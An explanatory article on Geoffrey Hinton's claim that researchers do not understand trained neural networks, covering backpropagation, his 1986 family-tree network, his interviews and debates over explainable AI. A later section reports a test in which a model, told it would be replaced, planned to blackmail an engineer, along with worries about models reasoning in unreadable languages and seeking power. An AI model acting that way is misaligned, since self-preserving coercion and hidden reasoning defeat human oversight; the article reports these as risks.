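# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI researchers do not understand their own systems, and how researchers have responded

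## What do people design in a neural network, and what is left to training?

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple connected units, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. Today's chatbots are neural networks. People write the procedure that finds these numbers but don't choose the numbers themselves, and nobody labels afterwards what each one is for. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make these systems possible, has said repeatedly that their makers do not understand exactly how the systems work. Some of his colleagues agree, and others think the claim is exaggerated or wrong. Much of that argument depends on which parts of a network people design and which parts come from training.

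Hinton was born in London in 1947. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a Cambridge degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh. He told University of Edinburgh interviewers in June 2024 that almost everyone there had thought neural networks were a waste of time. In the mid-1980s, at Carnegie Mellon University, he helped show what could be done with backpropagation, a method for working out how much each number in a network contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust that number. Several groups had invented the method independently, and Hinton does not claim to have invented it himself.

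He moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2012 he worked with two of his students there, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, on AlexNet, a network they entered in a photo-classification contest. The best earlier programs had stalled at an error rate of about 25 percent, counting an error whenever the right label was not among a program's first five guesses. AlexNet brought that down to 15 or 16 percent, Hinton recalled on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast *Machine Learning*, and much of the field changed direction. Google employed him half-time from 2013 to 2023, when he left and began warning the public about AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Press release* (2024), cited him for the Boltzmann machine,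 an earlier kind of network that Hinton described to the Edinburgh interviewers as "a great idea that never worked that well".

### Units, weights and a single step of training

A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the total input to unit *j* as *x*ⱼ = Σ *y*ᵢ*w*ⱼᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the output of unit *i* and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. The output of unit *j* is then *y*ⱼ = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*ⱼ)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Unit *i* raises this output if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Each unit also has a bias, an adjustable number added to its total input that raises or lowers its output. Newer networks mostly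 use other functions, but their units multiply and add in the same way.

The weights, also called parameters, stay fixed after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with each new input.

The units in a neural network are arranged in layers. Input units receive the data, output units produce the answer, and hidden units lie between them. The training examples specify what the output units should do in each case, but not what the hidden units should do. The learning procedure must determine when each hidden unit should be active, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

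Training starts from small random weights and improves them a little at a time. This example uses one weight and leaves out the fixed function. With an input of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the usual measure of error, half the squared difference, is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (output − right answer) × input, or −2. A negative slope means that raising the weight slightly will lower the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 to 0.7, the output becomes 1.4, and the error falls to 0.18. A second step raises the weight to 0.82 and lowers the error to about 0.065. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1, the correct value, without anyone entering that value.

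Hidden layers add a complication, because the error shows up only at the output, while a weight deep inside the network affects it through everything downstream. Backpropagation handles this by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. Once the program has the slopes for one layer, it calculates the share of the error for each hidden unit that feeds that layer. To do this, it multiplies the slope of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, then adds up the products. One backward pass gives a slope for every weight in the network and takes roughly as much computation as running the network forwards. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly at once.

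People design all of this and understand it in the ordinary sense that they can derive the equations, write the code and explain why each line is there. They also choose the number of layers, the measure of error, the learning rate and the training data. Training then determines the values of the weights and, through them, what the hidden units represent.

### Predicting the next word

In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, people also design the network and training sets the weights. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights. The model usually gets further training to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

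Language models are never given anything like a dictionary, as Wright (2026) points out in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton granted that such a system ends up with plenty of linguistic knowledge but added that "it wasn't put in by people". Training produces a long list of activations, called a vector, for each word. In *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton told On the Media that the advantage of vectors is that they can be more or less alike, whereas two symbols can only be the same or different. The vector for "cat" therefore carries information about what cats resemble.

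In July 2025, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company released the weights of a successor in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and its page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The closely related *Kimi K3* has 93 layers and the same number of parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion on any one token. Anyone with enough storage can download these files and look up any weight in them.

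### Two families of twelve

The network in Hinton's best-known early demonstration had a few hundred weights. He described it briefly in his 1986 letter to *Nature* with Rumelhart and Williams, and at more length in his own conference paper that year, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*.

The facts describe two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Hinton wrote the facts as triples such as "Colin has-father James", using twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. That gives 104 facts. The network had to produce the third term from the first two, which is why Hinton now calls it a tiny language model.

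The network had 24 input units for people, one each, and 12 for relationships. Hinton posed the question "Colin has-father?" by switching on the Colin unit and the has-father unit and leaving the rest off. He deliberately chose an unhelpful encoding, in which every person is equally different from every other and nothing marks Colin as English, young, or related to anybody. The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Those twelve hidden units fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 outputs, one per person. If every unit connects to every unit in the group it feeds, that makes 576 weights, plus the biases. Six units are too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit, so the network has to describe people by properties that several of them share.

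Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and held back the other four. The program went through these examples 1,500 times, adjusting the weights after each pass. By the end, the network's answers to all the training questions were correct, with the right output units above 0.8 and the others below 0.2.

Hinton did not find this especially surprising, since a network can simply store a hundred facts. The real test was the four facts left out of training. He trained the network twice from different random weights, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported only the perfect score in *Nature*.) Eight answers are not much evidence, but the questions were hard. The person in each question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the right one, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and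 outputs would have tended toward wrong answers. To answer correctly, the network needed to have learned something about the structure of families.

To find out what the six hidden units encoded, Hinton drew every weight from the person inputs to those units as a small rectangle, white for positive and black for negative, with a larger area for a larger weight. He put the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts directly below. Unit 1 mainly encoded whether a person was English or Italian. Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family the person belonged to.

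Nobody had programmed any of these concepts, and none of them was explicit in the examples. They emerged because they let the network store the facts more compactly. A father is always one generation above his child, so a network that represents generations can use a single regularity for many separate facts. Most of the other units representing people ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same pattern of activity, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. As a side effect, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the wrong family on the held-out questions.

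None of the six person units encoded sex, which seems odd for a network that had learned about kinship. Hinton explained that all twelve relationship words already determine the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One relationship unit supported this explanation, because all it did was predict the sex of the answer. Hinton added that if the relationships had included a word like "spouse", the sex of the first person would have helped to narrow down the answer. He could say what particular parts did, explain an unexpected result, and say how different training data would have changed it, which is a good standard for understanding a trained network.

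An even smaller network in the *Nature* letter can be explained completely. It has six inputs, each on or off, and its task is to detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about the middle. Training produced a solution with two hidden units. In each of them, the weights on mirror-image inputs are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero and both hidden units stay off. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no asymmetrical pattern can cancel. Any asymmetrical pattern switches on one of the hidden units, which shuts off the output. There are only 64 possible patterns, so a reader could check them all by hand.

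Even then, reading the weights left some questions unanswered. Hinton wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a learner should generalise from a set of examples. He could show only that the procedure gave sensible results in particular cases.

### Why the same inspection does not scale

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly five billion times as many weights as the family-tree network. A person looking at one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 89,000 years to see them all. Computers can look at them instead, so the number of weights is probably not the biggest problem.

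A bigger problem is knowing what a weight means. Hinton's six person units sat directly above inputs labelled with people's names, so a large weight from Colin to unit 2 is informative. Halfway up a network with 93 layers, a unit's inputs are other hidden units, and a reader can learn little from the weights until somebody has worked out what those units do. Hinton also knew the subject in advance, so he already had the concepts "generation" and "branch of the family" when the pattern appeared. There is no corresponding list of the concepts that help to predict the next word of any text.

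A network can represent a concept with a single unit or with a pattern across many units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the first scheme local and the second distributed. A local scheme is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed scheme, each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts, so someone who examines a single unit will find it active for many different reasons.

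Even the family-tree network was only partly interpretable. In the two 1986 papers, Hinton and his co-authors gave clear names to only three of the six person units. After every adjustment, the program shrank each weight by 0.2 percent, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Hinton added this "weight decay" to make the weights easier to interpret, but it sometimes caused two units to share one job, each with weights half the size. He told the University of Edinburgh interviewers that whenever he made a new way of displaying a network, "you discover that your beliefs about what was happening were wrong".

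Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. The term fits large neural networks a little awkwardly, since the person running one can print out every weight and activation. But researchers lack an account of what those numbers do, like the one Hinton could give for unit 2, and interpretability research tries to supply it. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, looks for the actual internal steps of a computation, at the level of detail that the 1 : 2 : 4 weights allow in the symmetry network. It has so far recovered some of those steps in large models.

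## What exactly has Hinton said about how well these systems are understood?

Hinton has made three separate complaints about neural networks, which press reports often treat as one. In 2017 he said that the field's methods were unsatisfactory and that somebody should invent better ones. In 2023 he told large audiences that people don't understand in detail how trained networks do what they do, and that he saw no sure way to keep AI systems safe once they are smarter than people. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two. For example, engineers sometimes abandon methods they understand well, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

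### 2017: backpropagation and capsules

Hinton made his best-known remark about backpropagation to Steve LeVine of the news site Axios at an AI conference in Toronto in September 2017. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of the method and added, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes the story at length.

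The remark caused a stir because almost everything in the field depended on backpropagation. Jon Cohen, a psychologist at Princeton, told MIT Technology Review that it was "what all of deep learning is based on". Deep learning is the usual name for training networks with many layers. Other scientists at the Toronto conference still expected backpropagation to keep a central role. Hinton had also told LeVine that the future depended on some graduate student who doubted everything he had said. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, opened *Deep Learning*, his critique asking whether the approach was about to hit a wall, with that line.

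TOPBOTS, a website about AI, quotes two reasons Hinton gave: "I don't think it's how the brain works" and "We clearly don't need all the labeled data". Labelled data are examples with the right answer attached, such as a photo tagged "cat". Image networks needed huge numbers of them, while infants learn what a cat is with very few labels.

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked Hinton what he had meant. Hinton answered that "the context of the conversation wasn't properly reported" (quoted by the blogger pbokelly, 2019, in *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence*). He said he had been talking about how to understand the brain, which might not use backpropagation at all. That explains the first of his reasons, but it explains his complaint about labelled data less well. LeVine also reported him as saying that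 big advances would probably need entirely new methods, so it seems likely that he was also advising AI researchers.

Later that year he told WIRED that the field was doing computer vision "just wrong", a remark that Futurism repeated in *We've Finally Created an AI Network That's Been Decades in the Making*. He complained that a network trained on ordinary photographs of cats may fail to recognise a cat seen from a new angle, so it needs millions of pictures to cover the possibilities.

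His alternative was the capsule network. A capsule is a small group of units whose joint activity describes one part of an object, including whether it is present, its position and its tilt. Each capsule predicts where the whole object should be. The capsule for a face becomes active when the nose and mouth capsules predict the same face, and stays off when the nose and mouth are in the wrong places, because their predictions then disagree. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, reported that a capsule network matched the best results on a standard set of handwritten digits and did considerably better than a conventional network on heavily overlapping digits.

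Handwritten digits are an easy test, though, and capsules never replaced conventional networks. They also didn't resolve Hinton's complaint to Axios, since he and his co-authors still used backpropagation to train them.

None of this was about whether people could explain a trained network. He came closest at another Toronto conference, where he said of existing neural nets, "We just sort of made them up", according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*. He meant the designs people had chosen were nothing special, which is a complaint about engineering. He addressed explanation in 2018 and 2020, when he argued against requiring AI systems to explain their decisions.

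### May 2023: leaving Google

Hinton's departure from Google made his worries front-page news. The headline of CBS News's *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023) gave the usual explanation, that he was leaving to talk about the dangers. Hinton said on Twitter that he had not left to criticise the company, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Two years later, in a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the story of the honest scientist who had to quit "a great story and it's a myth". He said he was 75, kept forgetting things when he programmed, and wanted to retire. His wish to speak about risks at a particular meeting affected only the exact timing. Google had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked.

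However, Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, gives Hinton's changed view of digital intelligence and his age as reasons for leaving.

He explained the change most fully in a May 2024 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Digital Watch published a machine-made transcript, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). At Google he had been trying to work out how analogue hardware could run a language model on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. This convinced him that digital computers have an advantage brains can never have. Engineers can give many identical copies of a digital model different parts of the training data, then combine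 the weight adjustments each copy calculates, so that every copy benefits from the data given to all the others. A person can pass on knowledge only by producing sentences and hoping somebody else's brain changes in the right way.

Hinton told Thompson that until early 2023 he had assumed for 50 years that AI would get better if people made it more like the brain. In 2017 he objected to backpropagation because brains probably don't use it. By 2023 he thought the system unlike the brain might be the better one. He has largely reversed his complaint about the methods, so the Axios remark is poor evidence of what he believes now.

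In these same weeks, Hinton said he was not optimistic about safety because he did not know "any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things" (The Decoder, 2023). That argument compares levels of intelligence and would apply even if researchers could explain every weight. He was less gloomy in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said that people might manage to keep smarter systems benevolent, but added "maybe not."

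### October 2023: the "60 Minutes" exchange

The passage people usually quote comes from an interview with Scott Pelley for the American television programme "60 Minutes", first broadcast on 8 October 2023. CBS News published the transcript as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The passage is only a few sentences long, and most of them contain an important qualification.

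Just before it, Hinton had said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He concluded that they probably had a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Pelley's voice-over adds that nobody fully understands this way of learning, and the programme then cuts back to Hinton.

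Hinton starts by claiming some knowledge: "We have a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing." The cut makes it hard to tell whether "it" means the learning process or the trained network, though his next answer is clearly about trained networks.

Once the system gets "really complicated", he continues, "we don't actually know what's going on" any more than we know what is going on in Pelley's brain. This is his strongest claim in the exchange. Neuroscientists know a good deal about brains, including how neurons fire and which regions handle vision, but they can't trace the steps by which Pelley arrived at a particular question. Hinton's comparison puts researchers in about the same position with large networks, where they know the general principles but can't trace the particular steps.

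The comparison is a little unfair to the people who study networks. They can record every activation, change any weight and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. They also know the learning rule, because people wrote it, whereas, as Hinton told One Decision, "We never did figure out how the brain actually learns".

In another interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he suggested that knowing a simple rule for changing connection strengths would be enough to know how the brain works. By that standard, people already know how neural networks work, since backpropagation is such a rule. Hinton evidently uses "how it works" to mean either how a system learns or what it does with what it has learned. When he says that people don't understand neural networks, he means the second.

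Pelley then objects that the system was designed by people. Hinton replies, "No, it wasn't." Taken literally, this is too strong, since people choose the network's layout and training data. Hinton immediately corrects it by saying that "we designed the learning algorithm", which he compares to designing the principle of evolution. Once the algorithm has run on enough data, he says, it produces complicated networks with useful skills, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

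Hinton took the word "exactly" from Pelley's question. It allows for partial explanations, like the one he gave for the unit that encoded generations in his family-tree network. Researchers could find many such units in a large model without refuting his claim. To refute it, they would need a nearly full account of how a large network does one of the complicated things it is good at.

### How far does the comparison with evolution go?

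Hinton's comparison with evolution answers a natural objection, that people must understand what they have made. Natural selection takes only a few sentences to state. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Someone who knows this still can't say how a kidney filters blood, which physiologists had to learn by opening up kidneys and studying them. Backpropagation takes about a page to describe, and the description leaves out nearly everything about the particular network that training will produce, because so much depends on the data. In both cases a simple procedure runs for a very long time and produces something complicated, and people who understand the procedure still have to study the result. Evolution has also produced organs that do several jobs at once, much like the hidden units in a distributed representation.

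Hinton had himself pointed out an important difference five years earlier, in his interview for *Architects of Intelligence*. Evolution has to measure the effect of a change, while backpropagation calculates it for all the weights at once. A mutation's effect shows only in how well its carriers survive and reproduce. An engineer could train a network in a similar way by nudging one weight, running the network again and keeping the change if the error fell. Trying each weight once in a network with a trillion weights would take a trillion runs, while backpropagation needs only one backward pass.

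People therefore know more about the history of a network than about that of a species. They can explain exactly why a given weight moved at any step of training, because moving it that way lowered the error on those examples. Engineers also choose the measure of error, and they can save copies of the network during training and compare them. Nobody chose a goal for evolution, and most of the intermediate organisms have left no trace.

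But we can know why each adjustment happened without knowing what the finished weights do together. A weight in the middle of a large network has changed many thousands of times, each time for a reason that depended on all the other weights at that moment. So the comparison supports Hinton's modest conclusion that designing the learner is different from designing what it learns. It gives no reason to think that trained networks must stay mysterious, since biologists eventually worked out how kidneys filter blood.

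Hinton used evolution for a different purpose in May 2026, at a conference in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton traced human tribalism to long competition between warring bands of chimps and said that competition between AI companies may likewise produce systems that "aren't nice beings towards us". This comparison was about what competition selects for, and it doesn't depend on whether people understand the systems that result.

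### 2024: why the middle of a network is hard to explain

In the May 2024 interview, Thompson asked Hinton why large networks are so hard to understand, which Hinton hadn't explained on "60 Minutes." Hinton gave two reasons.

Hinton began with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose a network must answer yes or no, and the data contain 600,000 weak regularities that favour yes and 300,000 that favour no, all equally strong. The answer is clearly yes. Removing 100,000 of the regularities that favour yes would not change it, so no small set of them explains the answer. A full explanation would have to cover all the regularities. In such cases, he said, there is "no reason to expect you should be able to get simple explanations".

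The point about the 600,000 clues is separate from the one about brains. If Hinton is right, a researcher could know everything about the network and still have no short explanation to give a patient or a judge. More research would help with networks that nobody has yet worked out, but it can't produce a short explanation where none exists. Hinton's example doesn't show how often large models behave this way, which is an empirical question.

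His second reason concerned single neurons, the units of a network. He said people have a chance of understanding a neuron if it connects directly to the inputs or outputs. Deep inside the network, a neuron matters for its marginal effect, which is how much the result would change if its activity changed slightly. That effect depends on the activity of all the other neurons.

The equation for a 1986-style unit shows what he meant. If the output of unit *i* changes slightly, the output of unit *j* changes by *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ)*w*ⱼᵢ times as much. Suppose the total input to unit *j* is 0. Its output is then 0.5, and the multiplier is 0.25 times the weight. If other units push the total up to 5, the output rises to about 0.993 and the multiplier falls to about 0.0066 times the weight. The weight between the two units hasn't changed, but unit *i* now has nearly 40 times less influence on unit *j*.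 Over several layers these multipliers combine along many paths, some positive and some negative, so the same unit can push the final answer up for one input and down for another.

Hinton said he had been trying to understand individual neurons for about 50 years. In the early days he even tried to set the weights of a small network by hand, using one mouse button to make a weight a little smaller, another to make it a little bigger, and the middle one to display its value. He said this was "really difficult" and that "back prop is much better."

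Thompson had also brought up recent work by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had found activity inside their model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. Thompson asked whether the same could be done for compassion. Hinton replied that he would get an empathetic model by training it on data that exhibit empathy, and went back to the difficulty with neurons. But Anthropic's researchers had looked for patterns spread across many neurons because single neurons are so hard to interpret. Hinton's objection was a good argument against explaining networks one neuron at a time, but he didn't say whether he thought it also applied to patterns.

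### How press reports strengthened the claim

Two days after the "60 Minutes" broadcast, Tech Newsday's *Hinton reveals complex realities of AI* (2023) reported Hinton as saying that one of the biggest risks of AI was that people may not fully understand how it works. It then quoted his line about having a rough idea, but Hinton had not been describing a risk when he said it. When Pelley asked him what the risks were, he talked about mass unemployment, and CBS News listed fake news, biased hiring and policing, and battlefield robots among his other immediate worries. He went on to say that the machines might take over.

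The summary of his One Decision interview also combines two complaints in one sentence, a warning that AI systems learn in ways people don't fully understand and may soon make decisions beyond human control. In the interview, he said that people don't program the rules into a network and that nobody knows how to make an AI benevolent, but he didn't use the summary's wording.

"The field does not understand its own systems" is another paraphrase of this kind, and it is stronger than what Hinton usually says. He generally says "we", which includes himself, and he grants that people understand the learning algorithm and have a rough idea of the rest, but says they lack an exact account of complicated networks. Some of his wording is sweeping, like the comparison with a brain, and a listener could fairly take the paraphrase from that. But critics don't contradict him by pointing out that researchers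 wrote the code, know the equations and can explain some units.

### 2024 to 2026: from how networks work to what they want

Hinton and Hopfield used the publicity of their Nobel Prize in October 2024 to warn that their discoveries carried profound risks for humanity, according to a photo caption in Lichtenberg's article. Since then, Hinton has talked more and more about control.

In July 2025 Hinton gave One Decision almost the same account of who designs what. With a neural network, he said, "you write some code that tells it how to learn", and it then learns from data. This time he added what that means for control. A programmer who dislikes what ordinary software does can change a few lines, but nobody wrote the lines that make a chatbot behave as it does. People's control over it is therefore more like a parent's control over a child, which works through rewards, punishments and, above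 all, good examples. Here his complaint about understanding supports his complaint about safety, but only up to a point, because people also steer networks by choosing what to train them on. Hinton recommends doing so, and objected to training chatbots on everything on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers".

In the same interview, Hinton raised a newer worry, that models might start reasoning in a language people can't read. Many models write out their reasoning in English before they answer. Hinton mentioned a test in which a model learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair, and was then told that the engineer planned to replace it. The model came up with a plan to blackmail him, and the people running the test could see it. "I wouldn't be surprised if they developed their own language for thinking," Hinton said, adding that nobody would then know what they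 were thinking. Researchers can get some use out of written reasoning without understanding a model's weights, so losing it would leave them worse off than they were when he spoke to Pelley.

Two weeks earlier he had told Thompson that an AI agent needs to be able to set its own subgoals, and that getting more power is an obvious one because it helps with almost any other goal. The transcript is Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In 2024 he had agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI is "an alien intelligence", and the title of his 2025 session referred to alien beings. He gave a lecture with the same title at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 26 May 2026. According to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026), he explained how AI works, then discussed the risk that it takes over and how people might live alongside it.

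By September 2026 he was briefing US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes an interview he gave to *The Atlantic* that month. He said an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that nobody had meant that. He worried that the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and he wanted governments to have independent evaluators test them. On 13 October the *Guardian* published an interview in which he gave people "a couple of years" to adapt to the alien beings. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined hundreds of scientists that day in signing an open letter, which calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails. Such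 a body could do much of this without knowing how the models compute anything.

He never withdrew what he told Pelley, but his recent warnings depend on it less. They are mostly about what very capable systems will try to do and how companies put too little effort into making those systems care about people. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News that people could still do plenty to prevent a disaster. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, quotes him as saying that the missing effort was in "figuring out how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

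## Why did Hinton once argue against requiring AI to explain itself?

In December 2018, almost five years before the "60 Minutes" interview, Hinton told WIRED that a legal duty to explain AI decisions would be "a complete disaster". He already thought that large networks could not be explained simply, but he treated this as an objection to the proposed law, not to the networks. He argued that people can't explain most of their own decisions either, so regulators should judge an AI system by how well it performs.

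Hinton illustrated his point about people by writing a 2 on a piece of paper and asking what makes it a two, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. People will name some features if pushed, he said, but he could show them other twos with none of those features. He thought radiologists were in the same position when they read a scan. In his interview with WNYC Studios, he said that a writer choosing the next word of a sentence has no idea why that word came to mind and can only "make up a story" afterwards, which will be partly true.

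Hinton's argument is convincing for recognising things, but less so for decisions about parole or loans. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. A judge may be wrong about how she reached a decision and still write reasons that a higher court can check against the law and the evidence. Hinton's example shows that people are bad at giving explanations, but someone who has lost a parole hearing may mainly want a justification.

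### What a right to an explanation might mean

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. People can also obtain information about automated systems that make decisions affecting their lives, according to *The Black Box Has Dark Corners*. Many commentators called this a "right to an explanation" but disagreed about what it required. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, complained in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it wasn't clear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

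Hinton's "complete disaster" is an exaggeration for a law that requires very little explanation, but a reasonable description of one that requires an account of a network's workings before anyone uses it. Under the first kind of law, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can work this out by running the network again with different debts, without knowing what any hidden unit does. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) calls the second kind of requirement "a particularly intractable problem" for neural networks, and warns that it would often amount to banning the system.

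Others had milder versions of his worry. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists fears that a duty to explain would hold back innovation, expose trade secrets and make systems less accurate, though its authors thought engineers could design systems to reduce the last two problems. Like Hinton, Peter Norvig, then Google's research chief, preferred to look at results. He thought a system's outputs were a more useful way to check its fairness, Computerworld reported in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*.

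### The surgeon with a 90% cure rate

Hinton made his argument on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked.

Out of 100 patients similar to those in the test, the AI surgeon cures 90 and the human cures 80, so choosing the AI halves the risk of failure from 20% to 10%. A law that banned the AI surgeon because it could not explain itself would leave ten more of every hundred such patients with cancer.

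Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, replied, "Let's talk about the 10%." She asked what would happen if the AI surgeon had learned from data that, like many controlled trials, included too many white men, and did consistently worse for Black people and women. She wrote that it seemed to matter who "you" are. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence that quotes both tweets, develops her objection. Doctors need to know which patients make up the AI's 10% of failures and the human's 20%, and how much the two groups overlap.

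To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose the test covered 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had unusual tumours that rarely appeared in the AI surgeon's training data.

| | Common tumours | Unusual tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI surgeon cures | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |
| Human surgeon cures | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The totals match Hinton's, but a patient with an unusual tumour is 35 percentage points more likely to be cured by the human surgeon. A hospital that sent each patient to the better surgeon for their type of tumour would cure 935 out of 1,000, more than either surgeon would cure alone. If unusual tumours made up more than 30% of a hospital's cases, the human would do better overall.

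The averages can mislead in other ways too. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo notes in *The AI/ML Wars* (Error Statistics, 2022) that the human surgeon may have been given the most difficult cases, which would make the AI surgeon look better than it is. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* points out that "the human surgeon" stands for many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90% of their patients.

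People can find these problems without looking inside the AI surgeon, by counting the cures separately for different kinds of patient and checking that the comparison is fair. So Crawford's reply is a good objection to relying on one average, but it does little to weaken Hinton's idea of regulating by performance.

It is hard to know which cases to separate. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had no medical meaning. A network like this can do well in one hospital and then lose accuracy when the hospital buys new equipment. Testers who knew that the network relied on the word would know to try images from other machines, so some understanding of a network can improve the tests.

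Vicki Boykis, who works with data, made fun of how tidy the choice was. In her version, both surgeons are black boxes and both cure 80% of patients. One uses an early version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, on a rented server that nobody has upgraded to Python 3. The other uses lookups in an Excel spreadsheet. "Do you want to live on this planet?" she asked. *All Boxes Are Black*, an essay that quotes her full reply, takes her to mean that people will probably have to choose between two badly built systems. A cure rate depends on the whole installation, including the software around the network, so a hospital can't assume that its own copy will match the published figure.

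Peter Wang, head of the software company Anaconda, was closer to Hinton's view. He replied that medicine is already a black box, because anyone who takes a pill is weighing the likelihood of a cure against the likelihood of complications.

### Rudin's case for models people can follow

In his question, Hinton assumes that the most accurate option is a black box, but Rudin thinks this is often false. She uses "black box" for any model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Instead, she proposes using interpretable models, whose own calculations people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She distinguishes these from "explained" black boxes, where a second model is built to imitate the first in simpler terms.

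She came to this view while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, she told Quanta Magazine (*Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand*, 2023). Nobody taught interpretability at the time, and her first attempt, with a black-box method, recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and with the data, which included cable records from the nineteenth century. Different algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. She could correct the data because people understood the models, and doing so made a much bigger difference.

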